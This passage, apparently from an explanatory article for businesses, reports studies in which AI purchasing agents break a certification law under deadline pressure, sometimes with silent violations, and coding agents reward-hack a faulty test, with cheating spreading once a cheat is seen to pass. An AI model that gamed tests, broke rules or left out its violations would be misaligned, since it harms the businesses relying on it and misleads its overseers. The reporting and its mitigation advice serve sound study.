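Across all versions, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. These figures overstate rule-breaking, because the instructions in some versions described the certificate as optional, and in others mentioned the regulation without ordering the model to follow it.

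The results for urgent requests are more worrying. When the wording was neutral, the fine was small and the employee mentioned a deadline, none of the twelve models complied with the law more than 9% of the time, though some had rarely complied under the same wording and fine even without a deadline. Adding an instruction to obey all laws whatever the user asked restored full compliance in only one model, and the other eleven stayed at 45% or below.

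A business should therefore write a legal requirement as a direct order and leave out the size of the fine. Having the purchasing software hide uncertified suppliers for orders above $1,000 would be safer still, because the agent could not then break the rule. In its January 2026 framework for AI agents, Singapore's government likewise advises businesses to limit an agent's tools and data before putting it to work. Okamoto and colleagues also recommend sending urgent requests to a person.

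Judging the assistant by results would have made matters worse. A manager who looked only at the budget would see each violation as a saving of $2,400. Reading the assistant's explanations would reveal more, since the regulation appeared in them for 96% of the 6,743 violations that the researchers classified. The other 4% were silent violations, with no mention of the regulation, and two of the most compliant models had the highest rates of these. Asking "can you double-check that?" also led many assistants to correct themselves. Most of the models were open-weight models that companies can run themselves, and stronger models may behave differently.

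### Cheating that spreads between agents

Businesses increasingly have AI agents work in teams, where each can see what the others have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly.

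Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Of those that saw that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, even without an example to copy. Among team agents that had no such message and no earlier work to copy, 4 of 68 cheated.

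All these agents had a clear written rule, so such a rule is not enough when agents can see that breaking it works. The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But about four-fifths of the agents in the study ran on a single OpenAI model, and all the tasks involved programming. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the study does not show how often cheating starts in real businesses.

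It does show how an outcome rule can go wrong without any further training. An honest agent either failed the faulty test or gave up, so a business that rewarded passing programs would have favored agents that cheated. Showing its agents which programs had passed would also have taught them how to exploit the test.

Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came before the record showed whether the cheat had passed, reducing cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Once the record showed that the check had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

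Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. Businesses can also start a new agent for each task. Among agents that continued to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference small enough to be chance.
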